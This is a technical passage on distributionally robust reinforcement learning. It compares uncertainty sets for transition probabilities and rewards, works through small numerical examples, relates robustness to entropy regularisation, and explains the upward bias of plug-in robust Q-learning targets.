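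If a contamination set has the same radius $\sigma$ for every state and action, the robust policy is the optimal policy for the nominal problem with discount factor $\gamma(1-\sigma)$. This is because the term $\gamma\sigma\min V$ in the Bellman update is the same for all states and actions, so it does not affect their ranking. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the new discount factor is 0.891, which shortens the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ from 100 steps to about nine. The robust policy is therefore more short-sighted, but two actions with equal nominal means remain tied, however different their risks.

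### Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler

The chi-square divergence is $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-p^0(s'))^2/p^0(s')$. It divides by $p^0$, so changing the probability of a rare state by 0.01 uses up more of the radius than the same change to a common state.

To find the worst case, we write $p=p^0(1+h)$, where $h$ is the relative change in each probability. The changes must average to zero under $p^0$, and the radius limits the average of $h^2$ to $\sigma$. The expected value changes by $\mathbb E_{p^0}[h\,(V-\bar V)]$, where $\bar V$ is the nominal mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at least $-\sqrt{\sigma\operatorname{Var}_{p^0}(V)}$, and choosing $h$ proportional to $\bar V-V$ attains this bound. The variance in the example is 14.56, so the worst case is $6.8-\sqrt{1.456}\approx5.59$.

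For large radii, this recipe would give the best states negative probabilities. In the example that happens above a radius of about 1.42. The exact dual of Shi and colleagues prevents it with a cap like the one for total variation:

$$\max_\alpha\Big\{\mathbb E_{p^0}\big[\min(V,\alpha)\big]-\sqrt{\sigma\operatorname{Var}_{p^0}\big(\min(V,\alpha)\big)}\Big\}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is $\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\big(p(s')/p^0(s')\big)$. Its dual, given for instance by Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023) in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, is

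$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_{p^0}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\sigma\Big\}.$$

Multiplying each nominal probability by $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$ and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the worst-case distribution. A smaller $\lambda$ shifts more probability to next states with low values. At a radius of 0.1, the best $\lambda$ is about 9.25, the probabilities become 0.32, 0.30 and 0.38, and the expected value falls to about 5.01.

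Neither divergence lets nature reach a state with nominal probability zero, because it would then be infinite. The state worth $-50$ therefore does not affect the worst case. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the Kullback–Leibler radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, nature can choose any single next state that has positive nominal probability, at every state and action. The agent then plans for the worst path that the nominal model allows. In the example the threshold is $\log5\approx1.61$.

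This restriction matters most when the nominal model is deterministic, as many physics simulators are. A chi-square or Kullback–Leibler ball of any radius then contains only the nominal distribution, so the robust operator equals the ordinary Bellman operator. Swapping the two arguments of the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the Burg entropy. Distributions in a Burg ball can include new states, but they cannot give zero probability to a state that is possible under the nominal model. In the three-state example, the worst case over a Burg ball with the same radius of 0.1 is 4.93.

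These dual forms need expectations under the true nominal distribution. Replacing those expectations with sample averages generally gives a biased estimate, as Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*. The section on sampling covers this problem.

### Wasserstein

The distances so far ignore how similar two states are. Moving probability from one robot posture to a nearly identical one uses as much total variation as moving it to a wreck. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far the probability moves. Given a distance $d$ between states and an exponent $q\ge1$, it is

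$$W_q(p,p^0)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\big[d(x,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all plans for moving the probability of one distribution onto the other. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use the dual

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{x\sim p^0}\Big[\min_y\big(V(y)+\lambda\,d(x,y)^q\big)\Big]-\lambda\sigma^q\Big\}.$$

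Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of transport. The worst case moves the probability at each nominal next state $x$ to the state $y$ that minimizes the value of $y$ plus the penalty for moving there.

The example needs distances between states, so we place the good, middling and bad states at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line and let $q=1$. Moving probability from good to bad loses 10 in value over two units of distance, or 5 per unit, while moving it from middling to bad loses 6 over one unit. Nature therefore shifts 0.1 of probability from the middling state to the bad one, and the value falls to 6.2. The dual gives the same value at $\lambda=6$, where it equals $6.8-0.6$.

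Distributions in a Wasserstein set can put probability on states that the nominal model never visits, provided they are close enough. If the state worth $-50$ lies one unit beyond the bad one, the worst case is 1.8. If it lies 20 units beyond, moving probability there uses too much of the allowed distance, and the worst case stays at 6.2. These sets suit robots, whose real next position is usually near the simulated one, but the designer has to supply a distance that reflects which errors are plausible. The dual also takes more computation than the others, because the inner minimum over $y$ requires comparing many pairs of states for each trial $\lambda$.

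### Why equal radii mean different things

The table shows the results at radius 0.1. The last column gives the smallest radius at which nature can make the bad state certain.

| Set | Worst probabilities (good, middling, bad) | Worst-case value | With an unvisited state worth −50 | Radius that forces the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 5.80 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
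| Contamination | 0.45, 0.27, 0.28 | 6.12 | 1.12 | 1 |
| Chi-square | 0.37, 0.32, 0.31 | 5.59 | 5.59 | 4 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.32, 0.30, 0.38 | 5.01 | 5.01 | 1.61 |
| Wasserstein | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 6.20 | 1.80 or 6.20 | 1.3 |

Under total variation, a radius of 0.1 is one eighth of the radius that allows certain disaster. Under chi-square it is only one fortieth, yet the worst-case value is lower. A worst-case value of exactly 5.8 requires a radius of 0.1 for total variation, 0.147 for contamination, about 0.069 for chi-square and about 0.032 for Kullback–Leibler. For small changes the Kullback–Leibler divergence is roughly half the chi-square divergence, but neither has a fixed conversion to total variation. An experiment that compares two sets at the same numerical radius therefore compares different amounts of caution.

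The choice of set can also change which action has the highest worst-case value. Suppose a safe action leads to the middling state with certainty. Its nominal value is 6, against 6.8 for the risky action in the example. Under total variation, the two actions have equal worst-case values at a radius of 0.2, since nature can also lower the safe action's value. Under chi-square and Kullback–Leibler, nature cannot lower the safe action's value because its outcome is certain, and the agent switches to it at radii of 0.044 and 0.021, respectively.

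Integral-probability-metric sets and double-sampling sets, two further constructions, come up later with the control experiments that use them.

### Fast exact updates

A robust sweep solves one such problem for every state and action. For L1 sets, each problem can be solved as a linear program, but the running time of general solvers can grow with the cube of the number of states. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, call this prohibitive for problems with only a few hundred states and use a homotopy method instead. The method starts at radius zero, where the worst-case distribution is the nominal one, and tracks how it changes as the radius grows.

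As the radius grows, the method moves probability from one state to one other state at a time. In the example, probability moves from the good state to the bad one until the good state has none left, at a total variation radius of 0.5, where the value is 1.8. Probability then moves from the middling state until the value reaches 0 at radius 0.8. The worst-case value is piecewise linear in the radius, so the method only has to find the breakpoints, and most of the computation is sorting. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of states. The method also handles weighted L1 distances, in which changing some probabilities uses up more of the radius than changing others. Several states may then receive probability, because moving it to a state that is slightly better than the worst one but has a lower weight can use less of the radius.

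The worst case is harder to compute for sets that are rectangular only by state, because all actions in a state share one budget. Ho and colleagues compute it by bisection. They guess a value $u$, find the smallest budget for each action that brings its value down to $u$, and add up these budgets. If the total is within the shared budget, the true worst case is at most $u$ and the next guess is lower; otherwise, the next guess is higher.

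We return to the risky and safe actions, ignore rewards and discounting, and give nature a total variation budget of 0.1 to split between the two. Lowering the risky action's value to $u$ requires a total variation of $(6.8-u)/10$, and lowering the safe action's value to $u$ requires $(6-u)/6$. Lowering both to 5.8 would require 0.133, which exceeds the budget. Lowering both to 5.925 requires exactly 0.1, so 5.925 is the worst-case value. The agent guarantees this value by taking the risky action with probability 3/8. If each action had its own budget of 0.1, the agent could guarantee only 5.8.

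Ho and colleagues timed single updates against Gurobi, a general-purpose commercial solver. For sets that are rectangular by state and action, with 50 to 400 states, the homotopy method was about 1,000 times faster on plain L1 sets and about 100 times faster on weighted ones. For sets that are rectangular only by state, the bisection method was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster in most tests and up to 49,000 times faster on random problems with 200 states and 200 actions. A bisection update still took about ten times as long as an ordinary update. The comparison with Gurobi overstates the advance for plain L1 sets that are rectangular by state and action, because Iyengar and others already had fast methods for those. For sets that are rectangular only by state, Ho and colleagues knew of no earlier fast method.

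Faster updates leave the number of sweeps unchanged. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2021), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, reduce that number by evaluating each policy only approximately before improving it. Careless alternation between evaluation and improvement can cycle forever, because one step maximises and the other minimises. Their algorithm has a guaranteed convergence rate at least as fast as that of robust value iteration, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster in their experiments.

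Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2022), in *Robust φ-Divergence MDPs*, extend the bisection idea to a family of distances that includes chi-square, Kullback–Leibler and the Burg entropy. For each guess, the method finds the distribution closest to the nominal one whose expected value is no higher than the guess. This reduces to a search over one or two numbers, and the full update takes only a logarithmic factor longer than an ordinary one. In tests on random problems with sets that are rectangular by state, a Kullback–Leibler update with 300 states and 300 actions took 0.18 seconds, compared with 216 seconds for the commercial solver MOSEK. The chi-square update was 74 times faster than MOSEK's.

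Efficient methods for Wasserstein sets have taken longer to develop. Grand-Clément and Kroer (2020), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP*, note that an earlier formulation relied on general convex programming, which may be intractable. They propose approximate updates that need little computation and let the user control their accuracy. All these methods work on tables of states.

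### Choosing the radius

If the nominal model comes from data, statistics can suggest a radius. Weissman and colleagues showed in 2003 that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, the L1 distance between the true distribution and the observed frequencies of $n$ samples is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac2n\log\frac{2^S-2}{\beta}},$$

where $S$ is the number of possible next states. For three next states, 100 samples and 95% confidence, this is 0.31, or 0.155 in total variation. If the observed frequencies match the example, the worst case is then 5.25. Covering 1,000 state-action pairs at once raises the total variation radius to 0.24. With 1,000 possible next states, the formula gives an L1 radius of 3.7 for a single pair. The largest possible L1 distance is 2, so the set contains every distribution and the bound is useless.

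*Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) attributes much of this excess to the fact that a confidence region protects against errors for every possible value function, while the Bellman update needs protection only for the one it computes. The difference can be large. For a single value function fixed in advance, with values between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the mean by 1.22 at 95% confidence with 100 samples, whether there are three next states or a thousand. The computed value function, however, is not fixed in advance, because it depends on the same data. The paper builds smaller Bayesian sets by avoiding the unnecessary protection, and the gain depends heavily on the prior.

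High confidence can also be a poor goal. In a portfolio problem in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017), the usual levels of 90%, 95% and 99% all gave overly conservative solutions. The paper also describes a reverse approach, in which the decision maker sets an acceptable result and looks for the decision that achieves it over the largest uncertainty set. If a value of 6 is acceptable, the risky action achieves it in the worst case for a total variation radius of up to 0.08.

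Statistical bounds cover sampling error but not systematic simulator error. Accounting for systematic error takes domain knowledge, which a single radius applied everywhere can misrepresent. In the earlier machine example, slow running had the better robust value because its survival probability was uncertain by only 0.01, against 0.1 for fast running. A common total variation radius of 0.1 would let the survival probability under slow running fall to 0.89. Its robust value would drop to 5.53, below the 7.14 of fast running, and the robust policy would run the machine fast. A common chi-square radius of 0.111 permits the same error under fast running but lets the survival probability under slow running fall only to 0.957, so slow running keeps the higher robust value, at 7.92. Chi-square fits this example better because the errors scale with the failure probability.

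The remaining option is to train with several radii and test each policy on altered environments. Xu and colleagues did this with a gambler who bets on coin flips and tries to reach a balance of 50. The nominal coin came up heads with probability 0.6, and they trained policies on Wasserstein sets with radii from 0.05 to 0.3. Policies trained with small radii did about as well as the ordinary optimal policy. Those trained with larger radii won more often when the true probability of heads was 0.5 or less, but the ordinary policy was best on the nominal coin.

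The radius affected the policy only when the set included an unfavourable coin. For a nominal probability of 0.7 and a radius of 0.2, the lowest probability of heads in the set is 0.5 under total variation, 0.495 under chi-square and about 0.39 under Kullback–Leibler. Xu and colleagues found that the policies for these sets behaved differently. When no set included a probability below 0.5, all the robust policies used the ordinary strategy. A radius that is too small can therefore add computation without changing the policy.

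Too large a radius makes the agent overcautious, and the danger is easy to underestimate because the radius applies at every step. With a contamination radius of 0.1, nature chooses the next state at least once in 20 steps with probability 88%. Tuning the radius on test environments can reveal overcaution, but the chosen radius then reflects the shifts the designer thought to test.

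## Uncertain rewards and the link to regularisation

So far, only the transition probabilities have been uncertain. Rewards can be wrong too, for instance when they come from a model trained on human judgements. Uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain transitions, because a wrong reward does not change where the agent goes next. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the visitation frequency, the expected discounted number of times that a policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's return is then $\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is linear in the rewards.

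### Separate intervals

In the simplest case, we know each reward only to within a half-width $\delta(s,a)$ around a nominal value $r_0(s,a)$. Nature always picks the bottom of the interval, so the robust operator is

$$(\mathcal TV)(s)=\max_a\Big[r_0(s,a)-\delta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big].$$

This is an ordinary Bellman operator with lower rewards. It needs no dual form, because the worst reward does not depend on $V$.

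If the half-width is the same everywhere, every value falls by $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ and the best policy stays the same, but unequal half-widths can change it. In the earlier machine example, the reward per step is 2 for running fast and 1.1 for running slow, and the nominal values are 10.53 and 10.09. Suppose the survival probabilities are exact, but the reward is uncertain by 0.2 for running fast and by 0.05 for running slow. The robust values are then 9.47 and 9.63, so running slow is better. If the reward for running slow is exact, an uncertainty of 0.083 in the reward for running fast is enough to make running slow better.

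Equal half-widths can also change the policy if they stop applying at some point. If the reward for slow running is raised to 1.2, slow running becomes the better mode under the nominal model, with a value of 11.01. If the rewards in both modes are then uncertain by 0.2, while a broken machine still earns exactly 0, the robust values are 9.17 for slow running and 9.47 for fast running, so the robust policy runs the machine fast. This happens because the worst case subtracts 0.2 at every step on which the machine runs, and a machine that breaks sooner runs for fewer steps. A designer who wants only to be cautious about the rewards therefore gets a policy that wears the machine out.

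### One budget for all actions in a state

Regularisation means adding a penalty to an objective, usually to keep the solution from becoming extreme. In reinforcement learning, the penalty often depends on the policy. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying random, and a Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps it close to a reference policy. An objective with such a penalty equals the worst-case return over a set of reward functions.

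Suppose nature can lower the rewards in a state by any vector $\Delta$ with $\sqrt{\sum_a\Delta(a)^2}\le\alpha$. The policy then loses $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Delta(a)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most $\alpha\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_2$, and nature attains the bound by making $\Delta$ proportional to the action probabilities. The robust operator for a fixed policy is therefore

$$(\mathcal T^\pi V)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r_0(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big]-\alpha\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_2.$$

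The norm is 1 for a deterministic policy and $1/\sqrt{A}$ for a uniform choice among $A$ actions, so the penalty is smaller when the policy spreads probability across actions. For example, with two actions worth 1 and 0.8 and $\alpha=0.5$, always choosing the better action guarantees 0.5, whereas choosing it with probability 0.65 guarantees 0.56. The best policy remains deterministic as long as $\alpha$ is at most 0.2, the gap between the two actions' values.

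Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that for any reward set that is rectangular by state, the robust value equals the value of a regularised problem. The penalty in each state is the largest loss that the set allows. Policy iteration on such a robust problem converges at the same rate as on an ordinary one.

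### Which reward errors an entropy bonus covers

We can also start from a common penalty and look for its reward set. Let the policy pay $\tau$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy $\pi_0$ in each state, where $\tau$ is called the temperature. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that nature can then lower the rewards in a state by any $\Delta$ that satisfies

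$$\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}\le1.$$

A negative $\Delta(a)$ is an increase. The worst choice is $\Delta(a)=\tau\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_0(a\mid s)\big)$, and its average under the policy is exactly the penalty.

One of their examples has two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8. With a uniform reference policy, the results at two temperatures are as follows.

| Temperature | Probability of the better action | Nominal reward | Worst-case reward | Worst case if the agent always takes the better action |
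|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.953 | 1.086 | 1.036 | 1.031 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.407 |

At the lower temperature, the regularised policy loses 0.014 of nominal reward and gains 0.005 of worst-case reward. At the higher temperature, it loses 0.128 and gains 0.554. The penalty offers useful protection only when large enough to change the policy considerably.

The set also excludes any error that lowers all rewards together. By Jensen's inequality, the constraint implies that the average reward under the reference policy cannot fall, so the reward of one action can fall only if that of another rises. No single reward can fall by more than $\tau\log(1/\pi_0(a\mid s))$. With ten equally likely reference actions and a temperature of 0.01, this limit is 0.023 per step.

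An entropy bonus gives the same best policy as a Kullback–Leibler penalty towards the uniform policy, because the two objectives differ by the constant $\tau\log A$. The guarantee is different, however, because without the reference policy the constraint becomes $\sum_ae^{\Delta(a)/\tau}\le1$, which forces every $\Delta(a)$ to be negative. As Brekelmans and colleagues point out, this set contains only reward increases, so it excludes the nominal reward. In the example at temperature 0.1, the "worst case" over this set is 1.105, which is more than the nominal value of either action. Derman and colleagues obtain the entropy bonus from a set with the same defect, in which the reward of each action rises by at least $\log(1/\pi(a\mid s))$.

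*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a related theorem for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds the policy's entropy at every step to the return. The theorem equates this objective with the worst-case return over rewards that satisfy a budget $\epsilon$ for the whole episode. It is stated for some positive $\epsilon$, but a calculation at temperature 1 shows that each unit of budget lowers the worst case by one unit. Equality therefore holds at $\epsilon=0$, where the worst-case reward is never below the nominal one. A budget of $\log A$ per step allows the nominal reward and gives the Kullback–Leibler objective. The best policy is the same for any fixed budget.

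The choice of reference also explains why, in their appendix, a higher temperature seems to make the policy less robust. Without a reference policy, the set shrinks as the temperature rises, because a higher temperature requires larger reward increases. When the reference policy is included, the set grows with temperature, as expected.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), by Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, covers any convex regulariser on the visitation frequencies. In the theorem, which Brekelmans and colleagues restate, nature may choose any reward function but incurs a penalty for departing from the nominal one. The best regularised return equals the minimum, over all reward functions, of the best ordinary return plus this penalty. Derman and colleagues object that a result about visitation frequencies provides no regularised Bellman operator. Brekelmans and colleagues partly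 address this by showing that, at the optimal policy, nature lowers each action's reward by its advantage. In the example at temperature 0.1, the better action loses 0.064 and the other gains 0.236, which leaves both worth 1.036.

Going from a chosen reward set to an entropy-regularised problem is harder. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for every set there is some reward function whose maximum-entropy policy is robust. The proof uses the logarithm of the robust policy as that reward, so constructing the reward requires already knowing the robust policy. Eysenbach and Levine later tested an approximation on ten random problems with five actions and five possible reward functions, and it achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward. Taking the lowest reward of each action separately, as the interval method does, achieved 56%, less than the 60% from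 choosing at random.

### Why uncertain transitions add a value-dependent penalty

An error in a transition probability matters only if the next states have different values, so the penalty for it has to depend on $V$. For example, the chi-square worst case in the previous section subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the next value.

Derman and colleagues derive a penalty of this kind for balls that are rectangular by state. Let nature change the rewards in a state by a vector of length at most $\alpha_r$ and the transition probabilities by a matrix of length at most $\alpha_P$. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to both gives the penalty

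$$\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_2\,\big(\alpha_r+\gamma\,\alpha_P\lVert V\rVert_2\big).$$

The resulting operator is called "twice regularised" because its penalty involves both the policy and the value function. An extended version of the paper, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), keeps the equivalence.

The formula is simple partly because the ball includes changes that do not sum to zero, so the altered "probabilities" need not sum to one. In the earlier example, with next values of 10, 6 and 0 and a nominal mean of 6.8, a radius of 0.1 lowers the expected value to 5.63, or to 6.09 if we allow only genuine distributions. With the unrestricted ball, adding a positive constant to all these values would also increase the penalty without changing the risk.

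This relaxation also weakens the contraction guarantee. A change of length $\alpha_P$ can raise the total probability by up to $\alpha_P\sqrt S$, where $S$ is the number of states, and the proof requires the total to stay below 1 after discounting. This means $\alpha_P$ must be below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt S)$, a limit that the standard robust operator does not have. For 100 states and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is about 0.001.

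The advantage of the penalty is speed. On a five-by-five grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.008 seconds with ordinary evaluation, 0.02 seconds with the penalty, and 54.8 seconds with a robust method that solved a minimisation problem at every update. The specialised solvers of Ho and colleagues would presumably narrow the gap between the last two.

### A lower bound from regularised values

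An earlier result uses regularisation only as a bound. Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the transition model as random, in the sense of "distributionally robust" that Ou and Bi prefer. Each of $n$ observed episodes gives an estimated model $\hat p_i$. The uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball of radius $\alpha$ around the empirical distribution over these models, and the robust value is the lowest average value over distributions in the ball. It satisfies

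$$V^\pi_{\text{rob}}(s)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nV^\pi_{\hat p_i}(s)-\alpha\,\frac{\beta\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ bounds the rewards and $\beta$ is a constant. The reason is that a small change in the transition model changes the value by at most a fixed multiple of its size. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the largest possible value and the other from the number of steps on which the error can act. The ball limits how far the models can move on average, and hence how far the average value can fall.

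The bound is safe but often loose. With $\beta=1$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier is 9,900, so a radius of 0.01 subtracts 99 from values that cannot exceed 100. The subtracted amount is the same for every policy, so it cannot make training more cautious. The theorem contains a sharper term that depends on the policy, but Derman and colleagues later acknowledged that this term has no explicit form. A second theorem extends the bound to linear function approximation, again with a constant that depends on the policy.

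Derman and Mannor also choose the radius so that, with high probability, the robust value is a lower bound on the policy's average performance on new models. With $m > 2$ state-action pairs, that radius shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/m}$, so halving it with 100 pairs would take $2^{100}$ times as much data.

### Rewards coupled across states

A single cause can affect rewards in many states, such as a miscalibrated sensor. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, give nature one budget for the whole reward function, $\lVert R-R_0\rVert_p\le\alpha$. Since the return is linear in the rewards, Hölder's inequality gives the worst case directly:

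$$\min_R J_R(\pi)=J_{R_0}(\pi)-\alpha\,\lVert d^\pi\rVert_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

For $p=2$, nature lowers each reward in proportion to how often the policy collects it. For $p=\infty$, it lowers all rewards by $\alpha$, again the harmless uniform shift. For $p=1$, it applies the entire reduction to the most visited state-action pairs.

| Reward set | Loss compared with the nominal return | How a policy can reduce the loss |
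|---|---|---|
| An interval for each state and action | $\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,\delta(s,a)$ | Avoid uncertain rewards |
| A ball for each state | $\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\alpha_s\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_q$ | Spread its choices within each state |
| One ball for all states and actions | $\alpha\lVert d^\pi\rVert_q$ | Spread its visits over states and actions |

The robust Bellman recursion gives the wrong answer here because it minimises separately in each state, which allows the full perturbation in every state at once. Gadot and colleagues prove that its fixed point is the robust value for the smallest state-rectangular set that contains the original one. If a deterministic policy visits 100 states equally often, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $p=2$, the recursion subtracts $100\alpha$ from the value, although the true loss is $10\alpha$.

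The error can change the ranking of policies. For example, a robot can either stay at one site for a reward of 1 per step or alternate between two sites for 0.95 per step, with $\gamma=0.9$. In the worst case, staying is worth $10-10\alpha$ and alternating is worth $9.5-7.08\alpha$, so alternating is better once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.17. The recursion subtracts $10\alpha$ from both, so it always ranks staying higher.

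To evaluate a fixed policy correctly, we first compute its visitation frequencies, which determine the worst-case reward function, and then apply the ordinary Bellman operator with those rewards. This operator is again a contraction with factor $\gamma$. Value iteration has no matching form, because changing the action in one state changes the visitation frequencies in other states, and so changes their penalties. Gadot and colleagues instead use policy gradients and prove that, for $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, the gap to the best robust return shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. Coupled rewards are therefore much easier to handle than coupled transitions. A stationary policy is also enough for any compact, convex reward set.

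In a small tabular test, Gadot and colleagues drew 1,000 reward functions from a correlated distribution that the agent did not know. Training with one overall budget gave a better average over the worst 5% of draws than training with a budget per state, and it was less sensitive to the radius. They then added the frequency penalty to PPO on a mountain-car task and a simulated four-legged robot, with ten random seeds each. The extent of a zone with a reward penalty was fixed in training and changed for testing. When the extent changed a lot, their method beat both plain PPO and domain randomisation, even though domain randomisation trained on several reward functions. Their method also beat plain PPO on the unchanged reward, so part of the gain may come from better training rather than from robustness to the reward.

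### Do ordinary entropy bonuses make policies robust?

Eysenbach and Levine argue that maximum-entropy methods are also robust to changes in the dynamics. Their theorem requires replacing the user's reward $r(s,a)$ during training with $\frac1T\log r(s,a)$ plus the entropy of the next state, where $T$ is the episode length. Computing this entropy generally requires a model of the dynamics. The theorem gives only a lower bound, and its uncertainty set is not one of the usual balls. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over Kullback–Leibler sets.

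The printed lower bound is also too high, because the proof drops the budget $\epsilon$ when it turns the constraint into a penalty. In a problem with a single state, a reward of 1 at each of ten steps and a policy that picks evenly between two actions, the return is always 10, but the formula gives a lower bound of $10\cdot2^{10}=10{,}240$. Subtracting the budget, here $10\log2$, inside the exponential lowers the bound to 10. More entropy therefore enlarges the set of dynamics that the bound covers but does not raise the corrected bound.

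The experiments give better support, mostly for large entropy coefficients. On benchmark tasks with altered masses, maximum-entropy training with a large coefficient did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness. In a pushing task, Eysenbach and Levine moved the puck mid-episode, and only the policy with the largest coefficient withstood large displacements. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst hole position. Standard and maximum-entropy policies both almost always succeeded for small shifts, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded at 1.5 to 2 centimetres, and both failed beyond that. The maximum-entropy policies had learned several routes to the goal, so some still worked when a change blocked or spoiled others.

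Their test of reward robustness is weaker evidence. They scored policies on the worst-case reward $r(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, whose average is the ordinary reward plus the policy's entropy. Maximum-entropy training optimises almost exactly this quantity, so it is unsurprising that it scored higher than standard training.

These results came from soft actor-critic, which includes future entropy in its value estimates. The usual entropy bonus in PPO rewards randomness only in the states of the current batch and does not change the critic's targets or the advantages. The equivalence theorems therefore do not apply directly to PPO with this bonus, except in one-step problems, where there is no future entropy.

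## Estimating robust targets from samples

The calculations so far took the nominal distribution as given, but a learning agent has only transitions drawn from it. Ordinary Q-learning works well with these samples. It keeps a table of action values $Q(s,a)$ and, after each transition to a next state $s'$, moves the entry slightly towards the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. For a fixed table, the average of this target over $s'$ is the Bellman update, because that update is linear in the nominal distribution. Each sampled target is therefore a noisy but unbiased estimate of the update, and the noise averages out over many visits.

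The worst-case expectation is generally not linear in the nominal distribution. The plug-in estimate treats the observed frequencies as the nominal distribution and computes the worst case around them. This estimate is too high on average, so a robust update made from few samples tends to be less cautious than intended.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

Let $f(p^0)$ be the lowest expected next value over the ball around $p^0$, for fixed values $V$. Take two nominal distributions and the worst-case distribution for each. For all the distances in this report, the even mixture of the two worst cases lies inside the ball around the even mixture of the two nominal distributions. The worst case around the mixture is therefore no higher than the average of the two separate worst cases, and the same holds for uneven mixtures. This makes $f$ convex. The observed frequencies $\hat p$ average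 to $p^0$, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb E[f(\hat p)]\;\ge\;f(\mathbb E[\hat p])=f(p^0).$$

Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each. With a total variation radius of 0.2, the worst case moves 0.2 of probability from the good state to the bad one, so the true robust value is 0.3. With two samples, the observed frequency of the good state is 1, 0.5 or 0, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The plug-in values are 0.8, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.35, so the plug-in estimate is biased upward. With one sample, the plug-in values are 0.8 or 0, which average 0.4. A chi-square ball of radius 0.16 gives the same true robust value but a larger bias.

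| Samples per estimate | Average plug-in value, total variation | Average plug-in value, chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.301 | 0.311 |
| Unlimited | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The dual form explains the optimism. For total variation, it caps the values at $\alpha$ and subtracts a penalty, here $0.2\alpha$. The best cap for the true distribution is 1. With the cap fixed at 1, a good sample gives 0.8 and a bad one gives $-0.2$, and the average is the correct 0.3. The plug-in estimate instead uses the best cap for each sample. For a bad sample that cap is 0, which gives 0 instead of $-0.2$ and raises the average to 0.4.

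With one sample, a Kullback–Leibler or chi-square ball of any radius contains only the observed outcome, so the algorithm reduces to ordinary Q-learning. With a total variation ball of radius $\sigma$, the one-sample target is $r+\gamma[(1-\sigma)V(s')+\sigma\min V]$. This is also the target for a contamination set of the same radius, which is smaller than the total variation ball, so the agent learns the robust values of the contamination set.

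More training does not remove this bias, because every update makes the same average error. The errors also accumulate through the recursion. If each update overstates the next value by 0.1, then at $\gamma=0.99$ the learned values end up 9.9 too high. A model-based method avoids this by computing one plug-in estimate from all the transitions stored so far, but it needs memory for every combination of state, action and next state.

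### Contamination sets and biases of the opposite sign

Contamination sets are the exception, because their worst-case expectation is linear in the nominal distribution. Wang and Zou (2021) use this linearity in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* to build a robust Q-learning algorithm that learns from a single continuing trajectory, with one transition per update. The algorithm converges to the optimal robust values for any discount factor below 1, and its finite-time error bound matches ordinary Q-learning's up to a constant factor. The bound assumes that the policy collecting the data keeps visiting every state and action.

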